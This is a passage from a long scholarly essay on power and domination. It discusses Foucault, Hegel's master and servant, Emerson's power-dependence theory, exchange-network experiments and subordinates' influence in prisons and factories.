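A single continuum also can't rank every case. The tenant who wins the dispute over the boiler every winter has resistance without reversal. Two soldiers who take command in alternate weeks, and must each obey without question while the other is in charge, have regular reversal but almost no resistance. Which pair is closer to domination depends on how much weight we give to resistance and to reversal. Freyenhagen recognises that the continuum may need several dimensions, and notes that people can leave a marriage more easily today than in the nineteenth century, while the roles inside it often remain fairly fixed.

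Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from what Foucault called "effects of domination". He takes these effects to arise when people accept a changeable relation as fixed, and so help to fix it. In a state of domination their beliefs make little difference, since a man in chains can't leave, whatever he believes. But suppose a tenant wrongly believes that his landlord can legally evict him for complaining. He never complains, and the tenancy becomes more rigid than the law makes it. A leaflet about tenants' rights might change this by correcting his belief. If the law did let the landlord evict him, the leaflet would only confirm his fears.

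This distinction helps explain why *Discipline and Punish* is mainly about subtle controls. Foucault quotes Joseph Servan, an eighteenth-century penal reformer, who thought a stupid despot binds slaves with iron chains, while a true politician binds them more firmly with their own ideas. Foucault objected that Servan had neglected the body, which training and surveillance also shape. But he agreed that people can come to enforce control on themselves without noticing, which makes it harder to resist.

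Freyenhagen's proposal is less secure as an interpretation of the phrase. In the 1983 interview, Foucault says that certain power relations produce "globally, an effect of domination". This could mean that many local relations add up to domination, whether or not anyone thinks of them as fixed. The difference matters to anyone trying to end such an arrangement. If belief holds a relation in place, a change of belief may be enough to loosen it, but domination that is the sum of many local relations may survive that change.

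### Fraser, Habermas and Taylor on his standards

Foucault's histories read like indictments of the prison and the asylum, but he declined to state the principles behind his criticism. In the 1980s the philosophers Nancy Fraser, Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor objected to this, and Habermas called the work "cryptonormative", meaning it relied on hidden values.

In Freyenhagen's summary, Taylor, Fraser and Habermas made overlapping complaints about Foucault. Taylor thought that Foucault's official position was neutral between values, which made his condemnations incoherent, and that exposing evils was no substitute for a standard of judgment. Fraser wanted a way to tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones. She complained that Foucault used one concept of power for very different practices, so he seemed to have to accept or condemn them all equally. Habermas held that Foucault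 took sides arbitrarily, because he could not provide a foundation for his criticism.

Freyenhagen replies that Foucault did openly state a standard. In the 1984 interview, Foucault says that no society can do without relations of power, and that the task is to conduct them with as little domination as possible. Freyenhagen argues that a purely negative aim like this can guide criticism without a picture of the good society, much as a doctor can treat an infection without a theory of perfect health. He also thinks the aim allows some domination. On his reconstruction, Foucault could accept holding a man down to prevent a rape, as the lesser evil.

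Freyenhagen says the critics assume what they need to prove, that a philosopher has to supply foundations. Foucault did not want to tell people what to do, because a thinker who poses as an authority may help fix in place the relations he is criticising. He described his books as attempts to change his own thinking and perhaps the reader's, and Freyenhagen thinks the critics were wrong to judge them as proofs.

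Freyenhagen's reply deals well with Fraser's complaint that Foucault had to treat all power alike, since it lets Foucault judge a conversation differently from a marriage in which power relations are frozen. It works less well for comparing cases. Freyenhagen grants that Foucault need see nothing wrong with parenting. But a baby can't change places with her mother and has few means of resisting her, so judged by resistance and reversal alone, the mother's care comes out worse than a marriage in which husband and wife take turns bullying each other. To avoid this result, we need to consider what a relation does to the people in it as well as how easily they could reverse it. The reply also rejects Habermas's demand without meeting it, so it gives someone who sees nothing wrong with domination no reason to change his mind.

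### Why the possibility of resistance is not a forecast

In the 1984 interview, Foucault's claim that every relation of power involves resistance means that resistance is possible. This follows from his definition of power, because he calls a relation physical constraint, not power, where resistance is impossible. The claim doesn't show that resistance is likely to succeed or that domination can't last. A tyranny of six months and a tyranny of six centuries both fit the definition, so long as the subjects could have done something else. If the tyrant made resistance impossible, his subjects would be no freer, but we would have to stop calling the relation power.

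To reach the conclusion, one would need empirical evidence that people will use the possibility of resistance, that their resistance will succeed, and that success will mean reversal or collapse and not just a smaller rent increase. One would also need evidence of how soon this will happen.

Even a chance of reversal that never disappears is not enough. Suppose a ruling family has a one in ten chance of falling in its first year, and that the risk halves with every year it survives. In the second year it is one in twenty, in the third one in forty, and so on. The family could fall in any year, however distant, because the risk never reaches zero. The chance that it never falls is nevertheless about 81 per cent, which we get by multiplying together its chances of surviving each year:

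0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The figures are invented, but they show that domination can be reversible every year and still be more likely than not to last forever.

Foucault states the premise more strongly in his 1976 book, where he writes that points of resistance "are present everywhere in the power network". This sounds like a claim that people actually resist. Evidence could count against it, as long as we don't treat every sigh or slow step as resistance. But even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that domination is short-lived, because the wives in Foucault's own example resisted and their position didn't change.

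He also says in that book that states of power are "always local and unstable", and remarks in passing that no type of stable subjugation has ever existed "given once and for all". But one type of subjugation can replace another while the same people stay in control. *Discipline and Punish* opens with the public dismemberment of a man named Damiens in 1757, followed by the timetable of a Paris prison eighty years later. The form of punishment had changed almost completely. As Freyenhagen explains it, Foucault thought the new form affected more people and reached more deeply into their lives. Instability of this sort may even favour the controller. In the 1976 book, Foucault lists the ways relations of force can change, including the "cumulative reinforcement of the strongest factor".

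Taylor and Fraser read Foucault's work as leaving no way out of power. Foucault denied this, writing in 1982 that every society has power relations but that this does not make the existing ones necessary. For example, a tenant may be able to leave a particular landlord even if every society has landlords, employers or parents.

In the 1984 interview, Foucault says that the problem in a state of domination is to know where resistance will develop. He asks, for example, whether a working class that is going to resist will do so through unions or parties, and whether it will use a strike, a revolution or opposition in parliament. He says the answer depends on the kind of domination and the precise form it takes.

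## How dependence gives the controlled power over the controller

In Foucault's account, people under power can always do something other than obey, but this does not explain why a controller should care what they do. A common explanation is that the controller needs something from them. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) gave the best-known version in a short passage of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where a master turns out to depend on his servant. Hegel's conclusion was narrower than the claim people often cite the passage to prove, that servants end up more powerful than their masters.

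### Hegel's master and servant

Hegel begins with two people who meet without any rank or shared law. Each is certain that he is a free, self-aware being and not merely a living thing, but this certainty stays private until someone else confirms it. Each therefore wants recognition, which means being treated as free by someone he regards as free. To show that he deserves recognition, each tries to prove that he values it above his life, and so they fight to the death.

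If one man kills the other, he loses the recognition he fought for, because a dead man can't recognise anyone. The fight leads to a lasting relation only if one of them submits in order to live. He becomes the servant (*Knecht*, also translated as "bondsman" and sometimes "slave"), and the other becomes the master.

The master now has someone who recognises him and who works on things so that he can simply enjoy them. Hegel thinks both gains are poorer than they look. The recognition comes from a man whom the master does not regard as free, so it can't give him what he fought for. Similarly, a theatre owner who orders his ushers to clap can't learn from their applause whether the play is good. The master's enjoyment also depends on another man's labour, and it ends once he has consumed what that man prepared.

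The servant comes to think of himself as someone with a mind of his own, though he didn't seek this. During the fight he feared for his whole existence, and Hegel thinks this terror loosened his attachment to everything he had taken for granted. In service he learns, day after day, to put his own wishes aside. Hegel describes work as "desire held in check", as when a cook can't eat the dinner he is about to serve. Work also lets the servant make things that last, such as a carpenter's table, and he sees his own skill and thought in them. Hegel insists that he needs both the fear and the work. A skilled servant who had never felt the terror would have only a stubborn pride in being good at a few things, and his fear would find no expression if he didn't work.

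Hegel describes a reversal in how the master and servant can understand themselves, but not in who rules. The servant discovers an independence that the master only thought he had, yet he remains a servant, and Hegel never shows him refusing an order. The next part of the book is about Stoicism, the ancient philosophy whose followers sought freedom in their own thinking, "whether on the throne or in chains". This would be a strange next step if the servant had just freed himself.

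Alexandre Kojève's Paris lectures of the 1930s made Hegel's passage on master and servant famous in France. Kojève read it as a sketch of world history in which the working slave eventually wins and masters disappear, but much of this came from Marx and from later chapters of Hegel's book. The passage itself shows only that the master needs the servant's labour and wants his recognition. These needs give the servant power if he can withhold what the master wants and the master can't get it elsewhere.

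### Patterson's objection

The sociologist Orlando Patterson denied that masters could get recognition only from their slaves. His *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) compares slaveholding societies from ancient Greece and Rome to the Americas, and defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natally alienated people have lost every claim on parents, kin and ancestors that people normally have by birth. Because dishonour is part of the definition, honour is as central to Patterson's account as recognition is to Hegel's.

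Patterson objected that Hegel had treated the master and the slave as if nobody else existed. Real masters lived among other free people, who could give them the recognition that a slave could not. A planter in the American South could have the respect of other planters, his family and white neighbours who owned no slaves, so it made little difference to him whether his slaves thought well of him. Patterson also pointed out that in many societies masters did not live off slave labour, and some kept slaves largely for prestige.

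The objection seems right about recognition, but it applies only partly to labour. A sugar planter had no crop without workers, but as long as he could buy new slaves, he depended very little on any one of those he already had. What the controlled can do depends a good deal on whether the controller needs a particular person or only the group.

### Emerson's equations

Hegel's argument concerns what the master wants, and Patterson's concerns where else he can get it. Emerson, who does not mention Hegel, included both in his definition of dependence. One party depends more on another the more it has invested in goals that the other can help or hinder, and less the more easily it can reach those goals outside the relation. These goals can be anything from oil to praise, including rewards that people get from a relation without consciously seeking them. An alternative reduces dependence less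 if it takes more money, time or effort, so a job two hours away does less to free an employee from his boss than one nearby.

Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He then takes as his premise that this power equals B's dependence on A, and that the same is true in the other direction:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. Both equations hold at the same time, so when each party wants something from the other, each has some power over the other. This power, like power in Weber's sense, may go untested for years. Emerson allows it to extend beyond the matter in which the dependence arises. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may let that person draw him into crime.

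Dependence in this broad sense can come from threats. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin, 1978) compares a gunman who demands your money or your life with a doctor who tells a patient that he will die within a year unless he can pay for an operation. The gunman's victim and the patient both want to live, and someone else controls whether they do. But the gunman created the need that he offers to satisfy. A master who forbids his slaves to own land or leave the estate similarly makes them depend on him by removing their other ways to support themselves.

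A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Calculating it requires a formula for dependence, and Emerson leaves the exact form open as an empirical question. For illustration, the simplest formula divides investment by outside availability.

Suppose that A is a fish merchant and B is a fisherman who sells to her. She cares a little about his catch, which we can score as 2, and can easily buy from other boats, which we can score as 4. He cares a great deal about selling, at 8, and has few other buyers, at 2. Then:

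Dab = 2/4 = 0.5

Dba = 8/2 = 4

The merchant's advantage is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, and she can tell him what to catch and when. Then a new road brings buyers from the city, which raises his alternatives to 8. Most of the other boats leave the harbour, which lowers her alternatives to 0.5. His dependence drops to 8/8 = 1 and hers rises to 2/0.5 = 4, so her advantage becomes 1 − 4 = −3. Although neither of them wants anything more or less than before, he can now set the terms.

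The result depends partly on the formula. If we gave people's wants more weight by squaring each investment before dividing, the same road and departing boats would leave the two balanced at 8 each. We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the change than about whether it amounts to a reversal.

### Cost reduction and the four balancing operations

Emerson thought that a stronger party tends to use its advantage, and that the weaker party then looks for relief. One form of relief, which he called cost reduction, makes the demands less painful without changing the dependence. If the merchant insists on a Sunday catch and the fisherman has always kept the Sabbath, he may come to think that God doesn't mind. He will suffer less, but the merchant will be as powerful as before and can make another demand next week. Emerson suspected that the same process lay behind what he called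 the "mark of oppression" in members of low castes, a submissive and apparently painless loss of freedom. He also used it to explain how children adopt their parents' rules. He thought cost reduction tends to deepen and stabilise both balanced and unbalanced relations.

Balancing operations change the dependence itself. Since each party's dependence has two components, there are four ways to make the parties equally dependent on each other. Emerson illustrates them with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and so take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. A can now play with C, so A gradually begins to dominate B. Emerson thinks this could happen without any of the children understanding why.

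- **Withdrawal.** B loses interest in playing with others.
- **New relations.** B makes friends with C, or with other children.
- **Giving status.** B gives A admiration or other rewards, so that A has more reason to keep playing with B.
- **Coalition.** B and C act as one, so that A can no longer play one off against the other.

When B befriends C, B has somebody else to play with, and A's hold on B weakens. If B instead forms a coalition with C, A has to deal with them together and has fewer choices. Emerson saw Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call to form such a coalition, and subjects do the same on a larger scale when they unite against rulers.

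Applied separately to the merchant and the fisherman, each operation could remove her advantage of 3.5:

| Change | Dab | Dba | A's advantage | Average dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| B's investment falls from 8 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B's alternatives rise from 2 to 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A's investment rises from 2 to 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A's alternatives fall from 4 to 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

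The last column shows what Emerson calls the cohesion of the relation. After withdrawal or the formation of new relations, the two people could part without much regret. If they instead give status or form a coalition, they need each other badly, so each has a great deal of power over the other. Emerson therefore rejects the idea that equal power cancels out. Close partners in crime may control each other far more than casual friends do, though neither relation has a dominant party.

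Emerson comes closest to Hegel in his discussion of giving status. He notes that prestige is useful for making someone dependent because the recipient often values it highly and the giver loses little by granting it. A courtier who flatters a king is trying to make the king need him. But Patterson's objection applies here too, because flattery gives the courtier power over the king only if the king can't get as much of it from someone else.

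### When the controller wants nothing

Suppose the merchant wants nothing the fisherman can provide. Her investment is zero, so her dependence on him is 0/4 = 0, and he has no power over her. If all the other boats leave, her dependence is still 0/0.5 = 0. A coalition of fishermen would have no power over her either if she wanted no fish at all. Giving her status might help them gain power if they could make her want something new, but in the limiting case they cannot.

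The fisherman can then reduce only his own dependence, by finding other buyers or wanting less. If his alternatives rose to 16, her advantage would fall from 4 to 0.5. He might eventually eliminate it, but he could never gain an advantage himself unless her wants changed, because his dependence can't fall below zero and hers is already zero.

The case of a controller who wants nothing from the people he controls is rarer than it sounds, because wanting something from people includes wanting them not to do something. A master who needs no labour from his slaves may still want them not to burn the barn, and he depends on them for that unless he can protect it some other way. If he hires a watchman, he changes his conduct because of what they might do. According to Baldwin, Jack Nagel once treated such costs as a sign of the weaker party's power over the stronger. Nagel later withdrew the general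 claim, because the weaker party may not want the effects it has. The slaves may gain nothing from the watchman's wages, and the watchman makes it harder for them to win anything by threatening a fire.

Simmel thought that nobody would rule people from whom he wanted nothing. But a conqueror may want people's land and not care about their labour. If he is strong enough to take the land anyway, they have little to bargain with, and his indifference may put them in more danger than a planter's greed for their labour would.

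### Why balance is not reversal

Emerson called unequal relations unstable, but his theory doesn't imply that the weaker party will become the stronger one. The four operations push a power advantage towards zero, and the imbalance that drives them is gone once it gets there, so a reversal needs some additional push. In the harbour, the departure of the other boats was enough by itself to balance the relation, at 4 each. The road then tipped it in the fisherman's favour, and nothing in the earlier imbalance caused anyone to build that road.

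The controller can also change the same quantities in the opposite direction. The merchant could buy up the trucks that use the new road, bring in boats from another port, or lend the fisherman money so that he needs her more. Emerson says little about a stronger party that anticipates a loss of power and defends its position. He also says that predicting which operation will occur, if any, requires looking at the particular case.

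Coalitions can also form in support of the controller. Emerson thought authority was power with a group behind it. In his example, a dean can make a lecturer hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car, they would side with the lecturer. The faculty's support therefore limits what the dean can demand, but within those limits a lecturer who refuses must defy his colleagues as well as the dean. A ruler whose subjects enforce his orders on one another may depend on them as a group but have little to fear from any one of them.

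A balanced relation can still be unequal. Emerson imagines a group of five whose dependence on its members runs from 5 for the most valued to 1 for the least valued. The members' dependence on the group runs the other way, from 1 to 5, because other groups would also welcome the most valued people. The group gives status to its top two members, and their dependence rises to match the group's dependence on them. The bottom two come to care less about what they wanted from the group, so their dependence falls from 4 and 5 to 2 and 1. These changes remove every power advantage, but the group still values its top member five times as highly as its bottom one.

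Withdrawal is hardest under the worst kinds of domination. A man can stop caring about promotion or company more easily than about food or avoiding a beating. If a master controls whether a slave lives, withdrawal reduces the slave's dependence only if he becomes willing to die. Simmel and Foucault both pointed to this last freedom, but a slave who uses it to weaken his master's power risks his life.

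### Exchange networks in the laboratory

In real cases, unlike examples with invented scores, it is hard to tell when the advantage has passed from one party to the other. Each party's power may concern a different kind of thing, as with the king's request and the assembly's vote. We could then learn that A depends on B more than it did last year, but not that A now depends on B more than B depends on A.

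Experimenters can avoid the problem by letting people bargain over the same resource. Emerson had already reported two experiments, without giving figures, in which people conformed more to a group when they had invested more in it and less when other groups accepted them. In the 1970s he and the sociologist Karen Cook turned to networks, in which each person's alternatives depend on everyone else's. *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) reviews forty years of these experiments.

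Cook and Emerson's 1978 experiment compared two kinds of network, in both of which everyone had the same number of possible partners. In the balanced network all exchanges were equally valuable, while in the unbalanced one exchanges with the central person were worth more. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, the gap between the central person's earnings and everyone else's became very small in the balanced network but persisted in the unbalanced one.

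This result supports Emerson's idea that dependence gives power. It also shows that a disadvantage can persist when people have no way to carry out a balancing operation. The weaker participants couldn't make the central person's exchanges less valuable or find partners outside the laboratory, and their disadvantage didn't fade with time.

In 1983, Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi developed what became the standard experimental design. They randomly assigned people to fixed positions in a five-person network. Linked pairs negotiated how to divide a fixed amount, and earned nothing if they failed to agree in time. Each person could complete an exchange with only one partner per round. The experimenters also restricted what participants knew, to limit the effect of any preference for fair shares.

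The valuable links in that network formed a line, which we can label F–E–D–E–F. The five people could make at most two exchanges in a round, and every valuable exchange involved an E. D and the two Fs therefore competed for two partners, and whoever missed out had a reason to offer better terms next time. Cook and her colleagues found that the people in the E positions did better than D, the person in the centre, because each E had a partner, F, who had no other valuable link.

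Researchers later used Emerson's idea to predict exact divisions. In Cook and Yamagishi's 1992 equi-dependence theory, a split between two people is stable when they depend on each other equally. Suppose four people stand in a line and each pair of neighbors can split 24 points. Under the theory, each inner person gets 16 points and each outer person gets 8. If an inner person left his outer partner, he would have to offer the other inner person the 16 she already gets, leaving 8 for himself. He therefore gains 8 by staying, and so does his outer partner, who has nobody else to deal with. Their gains over their fallbacks are equal, as in Nash's bargaining solution, even though their totals are not.

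In a 1984 experiment, Cook and Gillmore let two weak participants in a three-person network form a coalition against the strong one. Neuhofer and colleagues report that such coalitions did form, and that they were more likely when the imbalance was more severe. The coalition and the strong participant then earned almost the same, so the two sides were balanced. But if the two allies split their earnings evenly, each would still have had only about half as much as the strong participant.

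### Tests that complicate the theory

Equi-dependence has predicted exact shares poorly. David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, and Neuhofer and colleagues report that equi-dependence ranked ninth. The top-ranked theory combined a measure of position in the network with the idea that people resist poor terms less when they are likely to be left out. This result is serious evidence against the formula but much weaker evidence against Emerson's general claim, because the top-ranked theory also held that people concede more when they have poor prospects elsewhere.

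The experiments also depended on people bargaining over fixed terms, which is called *negotiated* exchange. In much of life, one person does another a favour without knowing whether it will be returned, which is called *reciprocal* exchange. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* tested the prediction that people with better alternatives would use their power less in reciprocal exchange. The laboratory results supported the reasoning behind this prediction but only some of its specific claims. If the prediction is broadly right, a master and a steward who trade favours over many years may live on more even terms than their alternatives would suggest.

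People may also leave good alternatives unused. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, proposed that when two parties have more equal power, and more total power, they exchange more often and feel good about it, and so begin to think of the relation as a unit. The theory predicts that they will then stay with each other despite attractive alternatives, exchange token gifts and put resources into joint ventures. Lawler and Yoon's three experiments supported the theory. An alternative that someone would never take does little to reduce his dependence. In Emerson's terms, his investment has grown, because he now values this partner as well as what the partner supplies.

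Most of the theories treat all exchanges as simultaneous, but each deal leaves the other people with fewer possible partners. Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt argued in 2008 that people who expect to lose partners this way should agree to more equal splits. A strong position may therefore be worth less to someone who could lose it partway through the round.

### Imbalance and mutual dependence

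Two relations can have the same power advantage and still differ greatly in how much power the weaker party has. The fisherman's dependence on the merchant is 4, and her dependence on him is 0.5. Suppose a shipyard's dependence on an engine maker is 23.5, and the engine maker's dependence on the shipyard is 20. The stronger party's advantage is 3.5 in both cases, but the shipyard can overcome a great deal of the engine maker's resistance, while the fisherman can overcome very little of the merchant's. Workers who control a scarce skill may be in the shipyard's position, with an employer who is stronger than they are but depends heavily on them.

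Business researchers took up this distinction because companies, like people, depend on one another for things they can't easily get elsewhere. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describe how Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a theory of organisations on Emerson's account in 1978. A standard case is General Motors, which needed car bodies that only Fisher Body could readily supply in volume, while Fisher needed General Motors, which bought most of what it made. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that managers try to reduce such dependence while giving up as little freedom as possible. They may look for other suppliers, form an alliance or invite a supplier's executive onto the board. The most binding option is to merge with the company they depend on.

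Emerson's paper already contained both dimensions, power imbalance and mutual dependence, under the names power advantage and cohesion. *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction* (1994) tested hypotheses about both in a simulated market. In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* (2005), Casciaro and Piskorski argued that resource dependence theory had remained more of an attractive metaphor than a basis for testing, partly because of ambiguities in the theory. They studied mergers and acquisitions between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000 and found that mutual dependence was a key driver of these deals, while power imbalance was an obstacle.

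The weaker company has the most to gain from absorbing a partner that can impose bad terms on it, but it may be the least able to do so. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain the argument, both one-sided and mutual dependence give a company a motive to merge. However, a weaker company has to overcome the resistance of a stronger partner that benefits from the existing terms, and it is better able to do this when the stronger partner also needs it.

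Davis and Cobb warn that Pfeffer and Salancik's early studies of mergers compared whole industries, and that a pattern among industries need not hold among the companies in them. Their example is the American presidential election of 2008. Well over 90 per cent of black voters supported Barack Obama, yet his share of a state's vote was slightly negatively correlated (−0.09) with the share of its residents who were black. The same caution applies to Casciaro and Piskorski's study so far as it uses dependence between industries as a measure of dependence between companies. An industry may depend heavily on steel, for example, while a particular company in it can choose among three suppliers.

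Gaining power may even leave a party worse off. Piskorski and Casciaro argue in *Social Forces* that this can happen when two parties depend heavily on each other. More relative power brings a larger share of what they produce together, but it also makes the terms seem less fair, so the two parties do business less often. For example, two equal partners might produce 100 and take 50 each. If one becomes stronger and takes 70 per cent, but the total shrinks to 60, that partner gets 42. Piskorski and Casciaro found support for their prediction in the profit rates of American industries from 1977 to 1992.

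This gives a controller a selfish reason not to use all of his power, if he understands what causes the loss. The reason lasts only as long as he needs the other party to keep dealing with him, since a merchant who doesn't want fish loses nothing when the fisherman stays at home.

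## Control from below in prisons, factories and app-managed work

A hotel manager can't inspect a receptionist's work before she pays for it, as a fish merchant can inspect a catch, because she wants him to deal with situations that neither of them can list in advance. She can tell him to follow the booking rules, but one night a family will turn up without a reservation while she is asleep. His *discretion* consists of the choices she leaves to him because she can't specify or watch them.

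He can trade his good judgment for favors. If his supervisor lets him swap shifts, he may go to some trouble to find the family a room. If she docks his pay for being five minutes late, he may follow the rules to the letter and send the family away. In Emerson's terms, she depends on him for his good judgment. She could reduce this dependence by writing more rules, installing a camera or hiring someone else, but all of these cost money, and she may decide that allowing the shift swaps is cheaper. Even if he threatens nothing, she may give way to avoid a month of sulking.

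### Giddens's dialectic of control

In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens argues that all forms of dependence offer subordinates some resources for influencing their superiors. He calls this the "dialectic of control".

The claim rests on his condition that an agent must be able to "act otherwise", either by intervening in events or by holding back. Someone who can no longer make a difference in either way is no longer an agent. But a prisoner who can choose whether to fold his blanket meets this condition, and he can still have no influence over the governor.

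In a 1982 essay quoted in *Power, Adaptation and Resistance in a Late-Modern Men's Prison* (Crewe, 2007), Giddens wrote that only someone "kept totally confined and controlled" has no part in the dialectic of control. Dickie-Clark (1984), in *Anthony Giddens's Theory of Structuration*, suggests a person in a strait-jacket as a possible example. He counts even suicide as a measure of autonomy, so the threshold for autonomy is about as low as Foucault's.

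Giddens thinks that people who say they had no choice were still acting. A man who signs a bad contract because his children are hungry understands what he is doing and has a reason for it, whereas blinking when something moves quickly near his eyes is a mere reaction. Giddens complains that some sociologists treat social constraints like forces of nature, as if these constraints pushed people around without their understanding.

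Thompson (1988), in *La teoría de la estructuración*, objects that Giddens's analysis of action does not adequately account for structural constraint. In a town with one mill, a widow could refuse to work there and so meet Giddens's condition, but she would go hungry and the owner would quickly replace her.

Giddens (1984) concedes part of this in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, a later part of the same book. He says that the dialectic always operates in power struggles, but that the use subordinates can make of their resources differs greatly between settings. The extent of that use is an empirical question, and a maximum-security prison is a hard test because prisoners seem to have so few resources.

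### Sykes on guards and inmates

For *The Society of Captives*, Sykes (1958) chose a maximum-security prison because it was the closest thing to a totalitarian system in American life. The New Jersey State Prison in Trenton had a 20-foot wall, and each guard in its towers had a shotgun, a revolver and gas grenades. Inside, about 300 staff governed about 1,200 men. The staff made the rules, charged inmates with breaking them and judged the charges. Sykes observed daily life, talked with guards and inmates, and studied the prison's records.

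Sykes found that this "total power" had serious defects. The inmates recognised the guards' authority but felt no moral duty to obey them. Force worked badly for running an ordinary day, since the guards were outnumbered and a beating doesn't make a man sew mailbags properly. The guards also had little to offer the inmates, and little to take from men who had already lost their freedom, their families' company and most of their possessions.

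A cellblock guard depended on the inmates because his superiors judged him partly by whether his block was quiet, clean and orderly. He also spent his days among them, often came to like some of them, and knew that they might hold him hostage in a riot. So he overlooked minor offences, and in return the inmates kept order where his superiors would notice. Some guards also let inmates take over small chores, such as paperwork or handing out supplies, until the inmates were making decisions that belonged to the guards.

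Both sides gain from such a bargain because they care about different things. Suppose a guard minds a fight ten times as much as a stolen sandwich, while an inmate values the sandwich more than the fight. If the guard ignores the theft and the inmate walks away from the fight, both are better off. The warden might not be, since the guard is leaving rules unenforced that the warden wants him to enforce.

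The inmates won concessions, and perhaps a more even balance with individual guards over daily routine, but they did not gain overall power over the guards. Guards still locked the cells at night, and inmates who benefited from the bargain still served their sentences.

Sykes thought these arrangements helped keep the prison running. The most influential inmates had something to lose from disorder, so they restrained the rest. He traced the 1952 riots at Trenton partly to officials' attempt to take back control, which weakened those inmates' position. His explanation is plausible, but inmates rioted in many American prisons that year, so pressures common to those prisons may also have contributed.

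Inmates can influence officials without such bargains. As Crewe recounts, the sociologist Thomas Mathiesen found in 1965 that individual prisoners had considerable influence when they criticised officials for breaking the officials' own norms. A prisoner with nothing to trade can say "your rules entitle me to a hearing" and rely on the official's wish, or need, to look consistent.

### When the guards have less to trade

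Prison authorities can respond by moving important decisions away from the people prisoners can influence. Crewe spent ten months observing life on the wings at Wellingborough, a medium-security English prison holding about 520 men, and interviewed 72 prisoners and 20 staff. Prisoners generally found the officers reasonable and approachable but rather powerless. Experienced prisoners remembered officers who could do whatever they liked.

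Prisoners cared most about getting out as soon as possible. Wing officers contributed reports, but managers and specialists such as psychologists and probation officers made the decisions. One man told Crewe, "The power of the pen is really mighty in prison nowadays". Being on excellent terms with a wing officer might therefore get a prisoner a quieter life but not an earlier release.

Officers still had some discretion because they helped decide which prisoners earned privileges under a scheme introduced in 1995. The privileges included extra visits, a television in the cell and permission to spend more of their own money. But these rewards gave prisoners a reason to supervise themselves. Open defiance was rare because most prisoners considered it unwise and useless, though Crewe found that some who appeared compliant resisted in less visible ways.

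The men at Wellingborough had benefited from earlier resistance. After widespread disturbances in 1990, the authorities improved sanitation and tried to eradicate racism and brutality among staff. They also built smaller wings, reduced communal space and installed more cameras, which made another collective protest harder. Crewe relies partly on long-serving prisoners for the comparison with the past. He warns that their memories may be selective and that many were comparing prisons with different levels of security, but notes that their accounts generally agreed with academic ones.

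### Crozier on the men who repaired the machines

The French sociologist Michel Crozier also found control from below in the factories of the state tobacco monopoly. In his first ten years at France's national research centre, according to *Michel Crozier's Long March*, he studied several of these factories, a postal cheque office, a bank, some insurance companies and a ministry. His account of the factories in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) draws mostly on interviews with the people who worked there.

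Supervisors in these factories had almost no discretion. Seniority determined which job a production worker got, and rules covered most other matters. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Each workshop had about a dozen maintenance men, skilled workers who had passed difficult tests to get the job. Only they could repair the machines, and the foremen didn't know enough to check what they said.

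The maintenance men protected this position. They taught one another by word of mouth, kept written instructions out of circulation and objected if a machine operator tried to make his own adjustments. A long stoppage could force operators to work harder afterwards or move them to another job, so the operators had good reason to stay friendly with the maintenance men, whatever they thought of them privately.

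The maintenance men controlled repairs. This was not a reversal of power, since it is doubtful that the foremen had ever controlled repairs, and management still ran everything else. Control over repairs put the maintenance men on a more even footing with their supervisors, but much of the burden fell on the operators, who were also subordinates. Control from below may therefore be control over other subordinates.

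Classic management theorists treated a worker as a pair of hands, and their successors added his feelings. Crozier objected that a worker also has a head and "is free to play his own game" (quoted in AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*). He thought this game helped to preserve the bureaucracy. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he describes a "vicious circle" in which people resist being treated mechanically and their resistance leads to more of the same treatment. Impersonal rules and centralised decisions leave fewer uncertainties, and controlling one of those that remain gives a person more power. People who suffer from this power then want more rules to protect them from it.

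Both sides can also use rules as a resource. Crozier credits this point to Alvin Gouldner, who studied an American industrial plant. A foreman may ignore a rule about breaks while his workers are cooperative and enforce it when they aren't. Workers can respond by insisting on another rule and doing only what it requires. So a controller who writes a rule to remove discretion creates a new choice about when to apply it.

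### Mechanic's lower participants

In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic proposed testable hypotheses about why some subordinates have more of this power than others. "Lower participants" are people near the bottom of a hierarchy, such as secretaries and hospital attendants. Mechanic based his hypotheses on other people's research and familiar examples, rather than a field study of his own.

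David Mechanic argued in 1962 that people low in an organization gain power when their superiors depend on them for access to information, people or equipment. They have more power if they are hard to replace, know things their superiors don't, and are willing to put effort into matters that bore their superiors. A university secretary, for example, may end up deciding about supplies and timetables because no professor wants the job. The professors could take these decisions back, but only by doing the work themselves.

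One of his cases came from Thomas Scheff's research in a state mental hospital. The doctors had too many patients and usually didn't stay long in the job, so they relied on the ward attendants to look after patients and report back. If a doctor tried to impose changes the attendants disliked, they could withhold information and stop shielding him from patients' requests. This gave them enough control to obstruct a reform of the hospital, but they remained attendants and didn't run it. An overworked doctor also had reason to prefer relying on the attendants to doing everything himself.

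Mechanic's hypotheses are hard to rank, because long-serving staff tend to be better informed, harder to replace and more useful to their colleagues. They suggest that a controller could reduce subordinates' power by recording what they know, making the work simple enough for a newcomer, and perhaps centralising decisions previously left to people on the spot. Companies can now do much of this with software.

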